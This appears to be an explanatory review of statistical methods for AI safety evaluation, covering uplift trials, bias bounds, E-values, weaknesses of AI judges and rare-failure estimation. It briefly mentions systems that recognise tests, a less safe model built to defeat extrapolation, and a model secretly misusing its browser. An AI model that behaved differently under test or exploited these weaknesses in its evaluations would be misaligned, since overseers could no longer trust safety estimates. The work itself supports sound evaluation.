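She could raise the threshold until the type I error rate in the third row was back to 2.5%. But if the outsiders performed the same as her own controls, she would then detect the 8-mark uplift only 61% of the time, less often than if she ignored the outsiders. The higher threshold would still be too low if the outsiders scored more than 5 marks below her controls.

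Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that this problem is general. Borrowing outside data typically can't increase power if the limit on type I errors must hold whatever the control arm's true average is. The outside results are fixed when the trial begins, so a rule for borrowing them is one way of testing the new data. For standard comparisons, such as the difference between two averages, statisticians know which test is most powerful for a given rate of type I errors, and that test doesn't use the outside results. A borrowing rule that detects more real effects must therefore produce more false positives in some circumstances.

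Some methods give outside controls less weight when their results differ from those of the trial's own controls, but this limit applies to those methods too. In the example, a standard test would miss a 5-mark difference between the two control groups 58% of the time.

Regulators may decide that the extra risk is worth taking, for instance when a disease is so rare that a full control arm is impossible. EFSPI (2026), a federation of drug-industry statisticians, records in the minutes of a May 2026 meeting that statisticians at European regulators are neither for nor against Bayesian methods. These regulators' statisticians remain concerned about type I errors, and when a company wants to borrow data for a trial in children, they want to discuss the scientific reason before the method.

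The theorem doesn't apply to prognostic adjustment, because this method uses outside data to learn which participants are likely to do well, not as evidence about the control arm's average. The extra information comes from facts about the new participants, such as their education, that a simple comparison of averages ignores. Methods such as PROCOVA can therefore gain power without producing more type I errors. The European statisticians were still somewhat sceptical about using this gain to recruit fewer people.

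### An uplift trial with no control arm

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system to 100 novices, and 20% of them complete a dangerous task. She has no control arm, but a model trained on earlier trials predicts that 10% would have succeeded without AI, so she reports an uplift of 10 percentage points. If 18% would actually have succeeded without AI, perhaps because these novices were more skilled than those in the earlier trials, the true uplift is 2 points.

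reported uplift = 20 − 10 = 10

true uplift = 20 − 18 = 2

error = 18 − 10 = 8

All of the model's error ends up in the reported uplift. As Yang points out, a model that predicted past control patients well may still be wrong about the new participants. The table compares typical results from three versions of the trial.

| Design | Reported uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with AI, predicted control rate | 10 points | 2.2 to 17.8 |
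| 1,000 with AI, predicted control rate | 10 points | 7.5 to 12.5 |
| 100 with AI, 100 real controls | 2 points | −8.9 to 12.9 |

The trial with real controls has the widest interval, but only that interval contains the true uplift of 2 points. Recruiting ten times as many AI users narrows the interval around the wrong estimate.

This trial would not meet the drug regulators' standards. Completing the task is an objective outcome, but success without AI is far from predictable. Typical forecasts for the real laboratory trial's control arm ranged from 8% to 30%. If the unaided rate could plausibly be as high as 30%, a success rate of 20% with AI says almost nothing about uplift. A success rate of 70% would be strong evidence of a large uplift, because no plausible error in the prediction could explain it. (Working out how large an error would overturn a conclusion is known as tipping-point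 analysis.)

A predicted control arm is better at showing that an AI system is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. The FDA advises against using external controls to claim that a drug is no worse than another, and a claim that AI adds no uplift has the same weakness. A drug's large benefit can be detected despite a moderate bias, but a finding of no difference could also result from bias cancelling out a real uplift.

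### Earlier AI systems as the control

An evaluator who tests an AI system directly, without human participants, can often avoid the problem by running the previous system again on the same prompts, with the same graders and software. This gives her a control group from the same period as the new system. No drug company can do this with past patients. She needs stored results only if the old system is no longer available or running it again costs too much. If she uses them, she should check that nothing else about the test has changed, including the software.

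An evaluator could also combine earlier systems into what economists call a synthetic control, a weighted average that matches the new system. Suppose the new system scores 55% on a cheap test, and two earlier ones scored 50% and 60%. Weighting the two equally gives 55%. If they scored 10% and 14% on an expensive test, the same weights predict 12% for the new system. A match on one cheap test is weak evidence, so the evaluator would want the weighted average to match the new system on many tests, as the synthetic California matched the real one over many years.

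If the new system scores 80% on the cheap test, no combination will match that score, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest score being averaged. This is useful because the evaluator can see that she has no suitable comparison. Some of the learned formulas for predicting benchmark scores were badly wrong for stronger models without any such warning. However, a new system could match the combination on every cheap test and still have a dangerous ability that none of those tests measure.

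The method is better suited to estimating what an update has done to a system already in use. Suppose weekly audits show that system A's unsafe rate has followed the average of systems B and C for months, at about 2%. The developer updates A, and its rate falls to 1.5%. In the same weeks, users discover new ways around safeguards, and the average for B and C rises to 2.5%. Comparing A before and after the update would show an improvement of 0.5 points, but the synthetic control predicts a rate of 2.5% without the update, which suggests that the update lowered the rate by a full point.

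That conclusion holds only if B and C have stayed the same, but their developers may have changed them without saying so. It also requires the new tricks to work equally well on all three systems. The audits would have to be large, since estimating a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 graded transcripts per system.

An evaluator who compares each new system only with its predecessor can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If a developer approves every version whose uplift is at most one percentage point higher than the last version's, uplift could rise by six points over six releases without any version failing. Drug researchers call a similar problem "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was tested against. Testing every version against the same early system as well would reveal the total increase.

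## Bounding the bias that remains

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so a study can have a narrow interval and still be badly wrong. Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* gives a clear example from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used insurance claims to imitate randomised drug trials. IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, found that the treatment helped, with a hazard ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.80 to 0.90). The imitation gave a ratio of 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23), so the same treatment appeared to do harm.

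A bias bound is a stated limit on errors that don't come from chance. If such errors could shift an estimate by up to half a percentage point, the evaluator extends both ends of its interval by half a point before comparing it with her threshold. The half point is hard to justify because a judge's own verdicts can't reveal the errors it shares with the system. The limit has to rest on outside evidence, such as expert grades or the predictor's past mistakes. If the evaluator has expert grades for a random sample, she can remove the judge's bias instead of bounding it, but she still needs a bound for any bias the sample doesn't capture, such as a difference between tests and ordinary use.

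### How much bias would change the decision

A tipping-point analysis works backwards from the decision. Suppose a developer will release a system only if less than 1% of its answers are unsafe, and a prediction based on earlier versions gives an interval with an upper limit of 0.8%.

tipping point = threshold − upper limit = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 percentage points

If the predictor has underestimated earlier versions' rates by 0.5 percentage points, the true rate could be 1.3%, and the developer can't rely on the prediction. The upper limit would have to be below 0.5% to allow for an error of that size. Only underestimates count against the release. If the predictor had always been 0.5 points too high, the developer would have a margin of safety as long as it kept overestimating.

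A short record of past errors gives a weak bound. If the developer has checked nine earlier versions and uses the largest error she found as the limit, there is a one in ten chance that the next error will be larger, even if the new version is the same kind as the old ones.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning when a control group is missing or unreliable. In *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, Díaz, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied it to nifurtimox, a drug for the parasitic infection Chagas disease. The outcome was whether blood tests still showed signs of the parasite 30 years after treatment. The original researchers had lost touch with over 90% of the untreated patients, so the two groups could not be usefully compared. They had also lost touch with 36 of the 55 treated patients. Díaz and colleagues cautiously counted all 36 as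 failures, which left 16 successes, or 29% of the 55.

They then calculated that the drug's apparent benefit would lose statistical significance if 19% of untreated patients cleared the infection. In earlier studies, the rate was about 5% in children and as low as 2% in adults, so the conclusion looks safe.

This worked because the unknown quantity was something doctors had already measured elsewhere. The rate at which novices complete a dangerous task without AI is much less certain. Díaz and colleagues also say researchers should fix the plausible range before the analysis, and suggest 10% would have been a cautious maximum here. A researcher who already knew the tipping point was 19% could easily persuade herself that nothing above 15% was plausible.

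### The transcript audit with a poorly known judge

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a review of causal methods, describes quantitative bias analysis as a set of methods for assessing how violated assumptions could affect an estimate. These methods recalculate the result under different assumptions about the bias.

In the transcript audit, the judge flags 2.88% of the transcripts. Those flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

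flagged rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true unsafe rate

Rearranging gives

true unsafe rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose the developer has no expert grades for this system, but grades from earlier systems suggest that the judge catches about 90% of unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags between 1% and 2.5% of safe ones. The table gives the true unsafe rate under different assumptions.

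| False-alarm rate | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 90% | Judge catches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With a 90% catch rate, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.1%. The developer can't tell whether the system meets a 1% threshold, because that depends on whether the false-alarm rate is above or below 2%. If the 20,000 transcripts are a random sample from a much larger set of conversations, sampling error adds about a quarter of a percentage point either way. A larger sample would reduce only this sampling error.

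Errors in the assumed false-alarm rate matter far more than errors in the catch rate because nearly all the transcripts are safe. When 1% are unsafe, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 99 times as far as the same error in the catch rate. For a safety decision, the developer should assume the lowest plausible false-alarm rate, which treats more of the flags as real. If that rate could be as low as 1%, she should accept the system only if the judge flags less than about 1.9% of the transcripts, and she should lower that limit further to allow for chance.

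The range of assumptions tested is the weak point of any such analysis. *Maternal Pre-Pregnancy BMI, Offspring Adiposity in Late Childhood, and Age of Weaning* tested three scenarios, which it called mild, moderate and strong, for an unmeasured factor that raised children's body mass index by 0.2 units. The factor was 20, 30 or 40 percentage points more common among the children of heavier mothers. A reader who thinks the factor could raise the index by a full unit would learn little from these scenarios.

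*Perceived emotional support mediates the association*, a study of adolescent mental health, left out each measured background factor in turn and recorded how far the estimate moved. It treated those shifts as the plausible effect of an unmeasured factor. An evaluator could do the same with a predicted control arm, removing factors such as education and laboratory experience one at a time. But this assumes that unrecorded factors matter no more than recorded ones. In the laboratory trial, few recorded characteristics predicted success at all. Removing them would barely move the prediction, so the evaluator would conclude that the bias was small even though she had not recorded the characteristics that mattered.

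### The E-value

The E-value avoids having to choose a range. It expresses how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away an observed association completely. The starting point is the risk ratio, RR, which is how many times as likely the outcome is in one group as in the other. When RR is above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the researcher first divides 1 by it. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* and illustrated it with a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones (interval 1.8 to 8.7). The study had adjusted for family income and education but not for smoking. The E-value is about 7.3, so smoking could explain the whole association only if it were linked to both formula feeding and infant death by risk ratios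 of about 7.3, or if one link were weaker and the other stronger. For the lower end of the interval, 1.8, the E-value is 3.0.

The formula comes from a limit on how much a factor can distort a risk ratio:

largest distortion = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is the factor's link with the outcome and b is its link with the treatment. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among mothers who didn't breastfeed, it could distort the ratio by a factor of at most 4 × 2 / 5 = 1.6, which would reduce 3.9 to about 2.4. The E-value is how large a and b would have to be, if they were equal, to account for the whole ratio.

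In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that a hidden factor could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it made people nine times as likely to smoke. Nobody could find such a factor. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, but randomised trials found that it increased the risk of heart disease. Díaz and colleagues note that a hidden factor whose odds ratio with the treatment was only 1.13 would have been enough to explain the apparent protection.

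The E-value also applies to an uplift trial without a control arm. If 20% of 100 AI users succeed and a model predicts 10% would succeed without AI, the risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.4. At the lower end of the interval for the AI users' success rate, about 12%, the E-value is 1.7. A skill that was 1.7 times as common among these novices as in the earlier trials, and made success 1.7 times as likely, might be enough to undermine the finding.

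Researchers often misread E-values. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) collected 516 of them from 87 papers. The median was 1.88 where researchers thought hidden factors were likely to affect the result and 1.82 where they thought this unlikely. Researchers had therefore drawn opposite conclusions from similar E-values, and only 19 of the papers compared their E-values with the strength of hidden factors expected in that field.

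Some researchers also treat the E-value as a test with a fixed threshold. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of testicular cancer, describes 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal relationship. A risk ratio of only 1.04 meets that threshold. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), replying to Blum's team in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, point out that the original papers gave no cut-offs, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on which factors the study has already adjusted for. They recommend comparing the E-value with the effects of factors the study did measure, and always reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. That second E-value can be much less reassuring. In *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review,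 it was about 1.16, compared with 1.63 for the main estimate.

The deeper objection is that the E-value is only the risk ratio on another scale and contains no information about which hidden factors exist. Even a large E-value offers little reassurance if the analysis omits several important factors, as VanderWeele and Mathur accept. The E-value also doesn't account for other sources of bias, such as earlier trials that measured success differently.

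It also cannot show that there is no effect. For AI safety, the more useful calculation is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to conceal a worrying uplift, a use that VanderWeele and Ding allow for. If a study finds a ratio of 1 and the evaluator would worry about 1.5, she puts 1.5 into the formula and gets 2.4. A hidden factor of that strength could make a real 50% increase look like no effect.

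### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison where the true effect is known to be zero. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 vaccines in American veterans that used infections in the first ten days after vaccination as a negative control, because the vaccine could not yet have any effect. If the vaccinated group had fewer infections in that period, the groups must have differed in some other way. RCT-DUPLICATE used similar outcomes, along with outcomes that had well-established positive or negative associations, to gauge how much bias remained in its insurance data.

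An evaluator who uses a model to predict the control arm could also have it predict participants' scores on a reasoning test taken before anyone had access to AI. A gap between the predicted and real scores can't be an effect of AI. To check a benchmark predictor, she could enter one system under two names and see whether the forecasts differ. This would probably catch a language model that bases its forecasts on a system's reputation.

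A failed check is more informative than a passed one. A judge that flags none of 1,000 harmless transcripts probably has few false alarms, but the check doesn't measure how many dangers the judge misses. The size of the error may also differ from one task to another, since a model could be off by two points on a reasoning test and ten on laboratory work.

### Comparison with trials of the same question

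The most direct evidence about bias comes from questions that researchers have answered both with and without random assignment. The table gives results from RCT-DUPLICATE and from a larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows the share of pairs in which chance could explain the difference between the two results. If chance were the only source of disagreement, this share would be about 95%.

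| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation | Difference within chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all trials | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, other imitations | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all pairs | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

Estimates can be accurate on average and still have large individual errors. In the 2026 review, the non-randomised ratio was 0.97 times the trial's on average, so there was almost no overall bias. But in 17% of pairs it was less than 0.70 or more than 1.43 times the trial's. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, found the same pattern, with a median ratio of 0.92 but "extreme" differences in 43.2% of comparisons. Some of this spread is due to chance, but an evaluator relying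 only on the 2026 review should still hesitate to act on a non-randomised risk ratio of 1.3, because errors large enough to produce that ratio when there is no real effect are fairly common.

These comparisons may be too favourable to non-randomised studies. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that seemed reproducible with insurance data because the data covered enough patients and recorded the main risk factors. Every study in the 2026 review came after the trial it imitated, and only 35% had a public protocol, so researchers could have adjusted their methods to match the trial's result or left failures unpublished. RCT-DUPLICATE completed two of its imitations before the trials' results were public. Both agreed with the trials, but one trial's interval, from 0.59 to 2.79, was so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

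AI evaluators have far fewer comparisons. Only two uplift trials have published forecasts that can be compared with their results, which is too few to justify a bound on the error in the next forecast.

### Judges with uncertain error rates

Several methods account for uncertainty in an AI judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a system's failure rate is below a threshold. Experts grade a small random sample, which the developer uses to estimate the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The developer then calculates what share of transcripts the judge would flag if the system's failure rate were exactly at the threshold. The system passes only if the share the judge actually flags is lower by a margin that grows with the uncertainty in the error rates.

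The test starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so a type I error means passing a system that should fail. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of this error stays near a chosen level, such as 5%. The approximation improves as the samples grow, but they warn that it may be less accurate when failures are rare. The guarantee requires that the graded transcripts come from the same system and kind of use as the rest, and that the developer choose the judge using separate data.

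The margin can be so large that the judge becomes useless. The table applies the method to the transcript audit with a 1% threshold, a 5% limit on type I errors and 1,000 expert grades. The judge catches 90% of unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones.

| Evidence | The system passes if | True unsafe rate at which it passes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | Experts find four or fewer unsafe transcripts | About 0.5% |
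| Judge, with error rates estimated from those grades | The judge flags less than about 2.1% | About 0.1% or lower |
| Judge, with error rates known exactly | The judge flags less than about 2.7% | About 0.8% |

A developer whose system is unsafe 0.5% of the time would do better to ignore the judge, unless she somehow knew its error rates exactly. By Feng and colleagues' formula, the judge would help in this case only if it wrongly flagged less than about 0.2% of safe transcripts. Good judges did help in their experiments, where failures were much more common. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered inference usually detected safe systems more often than their test did, but they claim their method has the advantage of showing the developer what is wrong with her judge.

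*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the judge's errors to estimate the unsafe rate more precisely from few expert grades. The method finds the unsafe rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate that together best fit all the verdicts, considering only error rates within a plausible range. On a dataset of unsafe answers, this reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the leading alternatives. A version that set separate limits according to the judge's confidence reduced it by over 30% when expert grades were scarce.

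The method doesn't guarantee a limit on the error of any particular estimate. By default, the plausible ranges for the judge's error rates are 75% intervals calculated from the expert grades, so each should miss the true rate about one time in four. Shen and colleagues prove that if the developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias remains however much data she collects, while the scatter shrinks towards zero. Their proof doesn't cover ranges estimated from the same grades as the unsafe rate, although they estimate the ranges this way in practice.

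*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) bounds a judge's bias without expert grades. The method changes something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, and measures how far the judge's scores move. It then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. This guarantees that a change of the kind tested has a probability of at most δ of moving the scores by more than a chosen amount, τ. With τ at 0.5 points and δ at 1%, the adjusted scores of four judges correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

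Compressing the scores provides most of the protection. With those settings, the theorem requires the typical shift to be below about 0.035 points before any noise is added, and less noise would also meet this requirement. The guarantee covers only the biases the evaluator measured and unknown biases that are no larger.

The guarantee also concerns the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. Feuer and colleagues define the ideal judgment as what the judge would have said without the unwanted influence, even if that judgment is wrong, and they make no claim about absolute accuracy. A judge that passed every transcript would meet the guarantee perfectly, because changes in formatting could not alter its verdicts, but it would miss every unsafe answer. A developer could use the method to stop a system from raising its score through style, but would still need expert grades to bound the error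 in the system's estimated unsafe rate.

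## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand, but a system that holds a billion conversations will produce about a thousand such failures. If even one could be catastrophic, the developer needs to know the rate before release. Measuring such a low rate takes so many runs that prediction is most tempting here, but the need for so many runs also makes the prediction hard to check.

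### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a developer makes n independent runs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

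p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a thousand runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. At GDPval's $86 a review, having experts grade three million runs would cost $258 million. Adding an AI judge would at best halve that cost if the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures. If the judge replaces the experts and catches only a quarter of failures, the developer needs 12 million runs with none flagged to rule out the same rate.

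The runs must also be a random sample of the use being evaluated. Three million runs made up of 3,000 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts give little evidence about other prompts. If the 1,000 prompts are drawn at random, a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of use has about a 37% chance of not appearing among them.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in OpenAI users' past conversations. This makes the sample realistic, but the rule of three still applies. They note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

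### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An evaluator can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. A prompt that the system refuses on one attempt may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the failures that a much larger number would cause.

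1. Draw 100 to 1,000 prompts at random from the kind of use the forecast is about.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p. The evaluator can sample many answers or, more cheaply, look up the probability the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
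4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold step in rarity multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. On the straight line, each further tenfold step multiplies it by two-thirds again. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest of a million.

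The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values drawn from many kinds of distribution tend toward one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel. They tested it on requests to Claude models for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000. The table compares their method's typical error with that of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

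| Forecast | Tail extrapolation | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 240 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of about 6 | Factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |

For the riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by a factor of far more than 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low. These tests mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that test, the typical error for the riskiest prompt was only a factor of about 1.5.

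The tests extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the sample size, while real deployments can involve billions of queries. The method also assumes that failures outside the sample have the same causes as the near-failures inside it. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a phrase that makes the system fail every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly not include the phrase, and the other prompts' elicitation probabilities are unaffected by it, so the line would fit just as well whether or not the phrase existed.

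### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a version of their model with less safety training, which gives harmful answers much more often. Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, mixes the two versions. Before each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, that determines its probability. The mixed model uses

mixed logit = α × safer model's logit + (1 − α) × less safe model's logit

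The evaluator starts at α = 0.95, close to the safer model alone (α = 1), and lowers α in steps of 0.05 until at least five of ten answers are harmful. She then raises α again, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, until a step produces no harmful answers. To estimate the safer model's failure rate, she fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extends it to α = 1.

The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy altered to stop refusing requests. They chose harmful requests that the original had not complied with in 100 attempts, and tried to predict which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The method did this as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many runs. This reduction in runs is for sorting requests into two groups, which doesn't require accurate compliance rates. A method that underestimated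 every rate tenfold would sort them equally well.

The method needs a related model in which the failure is common, and the straight line must hold all the way to the safer model. When a model makes one choice between a safe word and a harmful one, the line follows from the formula once failures are rare. The line is not guaranteed to hold for long answers, or when a system can fail in several ways.

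Suppose an agent can either act safely or destroy data by deleting or overwriting it. When they destroy data, the less safe version of the agent nearly always deletes it, but the safer version usually overwrites it.

| Weight on the safer model (α) | Deletes data | Overwrites data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1 | 20% | 1 in 27 million |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 1 in 4 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 in 700,000 |
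| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

With 100 runs at each step, the evaluator will see only deletions. Her line will predict about three failures in a million, but the safer model's true rate is about 100 in a million.

A critic of the method raised this problem and pointed out that a less safe model built to defeat the test could make it worse by giving one kind of failure such a high logit that the mixtures would almost never show any other kind. The critic proposed capping how much more likely the mixture can make each word than the safer model does. If the caps together prevent any outcome from becoming more than 1,000 times as likely, and the mixture fails in 10% of runs, the safer model must fail in at least 1 in 10,000 runs. But this gives only a lower limit on the failure rate, and a safety case needs an upper one. One of the developers replied that capping is a way to choose which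 model to sample from, so it belongs with importance sampling. That is a fair description, but it doesn't answer the objection to extrapolation.

### Reweighting real failures

Importance sampling also runs a less safe model, but it replaces the fitted line with a calculation. The evaluator weights each failure she observes by how likely the safer model was to produce exactly the same output:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of (safer model's probability / less safe model's probability)

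She can calculate both probabilities by having each model score the text. In the example, about 500 of 1,000 runs of the less safe model will delete data. Each counts as 0.000002 of a failure, so the estimated rate is one in a million, which matches the safer model's true rate of deletion. The estimate is unbiased as long as the less safe model can produce every failure the safer one can, though a poor choice of less safe model makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample.

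Averaged over all possible audits, the estimate is exactly right, but it can vary enormously from one audit to the next. The less safe model overwrites data only once in 100 million runs, so about one audit in 100,000 would include an overwrite. The evaluator would count that overwrite as 10,000 failures and report an impossible rate of 1,000%. In nearly every other audit she would report one in a million, about a hundred times too low, with a narrow interval. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an evaluator can't use the weights she has observed to certify that she has covered the failures she hasn't observed.

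She can limit the weights by taking some runs from the safer model. If a tenth of the runs come from it, no failure can have a weight above ten. But finding an overwrite would then take about 100,000 runs, ten times as many as with the safer model alone.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) made less safe versions of five open models by adjusting their internal activations, and tuned the adjustment to reduce the scatter in its estimates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept the model unchanged and used a larger share of the kinds of prompts that had already caused errors.

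| Study | Failure | Rates tested | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to a given request | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer runs |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers to school mathematics problems | About 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 156 times fewer runs |
| Yang and colleagues | A chosen word appearing in a short text | Down to 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for the rarest words |

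The last result is the most impressive but the furthest from a safety test. Yang and colleagues could check such low rates only because the probability that a model will use a given word can be read directly from its output. Measuring a one-in-a-billion rate to within about 10% by plain sampling would take around 100 billion runs. When the event required three words in any order, their method used more computing than plain sampling in four of five cases and one-eleventh as much in the fifth. An agent that has to take several steps to cause harm may be more like these three-word events.

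Kim and colleagues' method needs some failures to learn from, and they excluded model-problem pairs with too few. On one problem, one model made 82% of its errors when a particular fraction was 2/7, which is why concentrating on risky prompts saved so much. Dangerous failures may be less concentrated, so the savings may be smaller.

It isn't settled whether reweighting or extrapolation works better in practice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling tended to beat extrapolation from a model's internal activations. Logit Path Extrapolation beat importance sampling in its developers' tests, but the developers sampled from the altered copy of Qwen without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Both approaches need access to the model's word probabilities, and often to its weights, which outside evaluators rarely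 have. They also need a judge with very few false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, its flags alone can't measure a failure rate of one in a million under plain sampling.

### Why a few observed failures cannot confirm a rate

Suppose a developer predicts one failure per million runs and then makes a million runs to check. The table shows what the developer could infer about the true rate from different results.

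| Failures in a million runs | 95% interval for the rate per million | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

A single failure would match her prediction exactly, but it would be only weak evidence against a prediction several times higher or lower. Seeing no failures would be even less informative. If the true rate were one in 10 million, she would see none about 90% of the time, and if it were one in a billion, 99.9% of the time, so a million runs without a failure can't show which of those two rates is right, though one is a hundred times the other. The test runs may also understate the rate if the system recognises them as tests.

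Correctly predicting more common failures is only indirect evidence that a method can predict rarer ones. A method that works for failures at a rate of one in 10,000 may miss a different kind of failure that matters at one in 100 million, such as one involving the phrase that appears in one prompt in ten million.

### Comparing versions and deciding where to test

A forecast can be wrong about how often a failure occurs but right about which of two model versions fails more often. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Their forecasts of the rates themselves were less reliable, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. In the worst case, they predicted that the model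 would secretly use its web browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. These failures were common enough to count after release, so the 84% may not apply to much rarer ones.

Comparisons are easier when every model faces the same prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts and searched in stages for those that produced extremely long or repetitive answers. A one-in-10,000 event is much easier to estimate when it is broken into four steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method works from a model's answers alone, but it needs a scale of severity, such as length, to define the steps. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for controlled comparison and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

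Forecasts can also help an evaluator decide how to allocate her runs. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner, and 79% when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates the changes a round of training made to a model's logits, so that behaviour normally seen once in a million samples can be found with far fewer samples. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of a hundred or more. One rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%.

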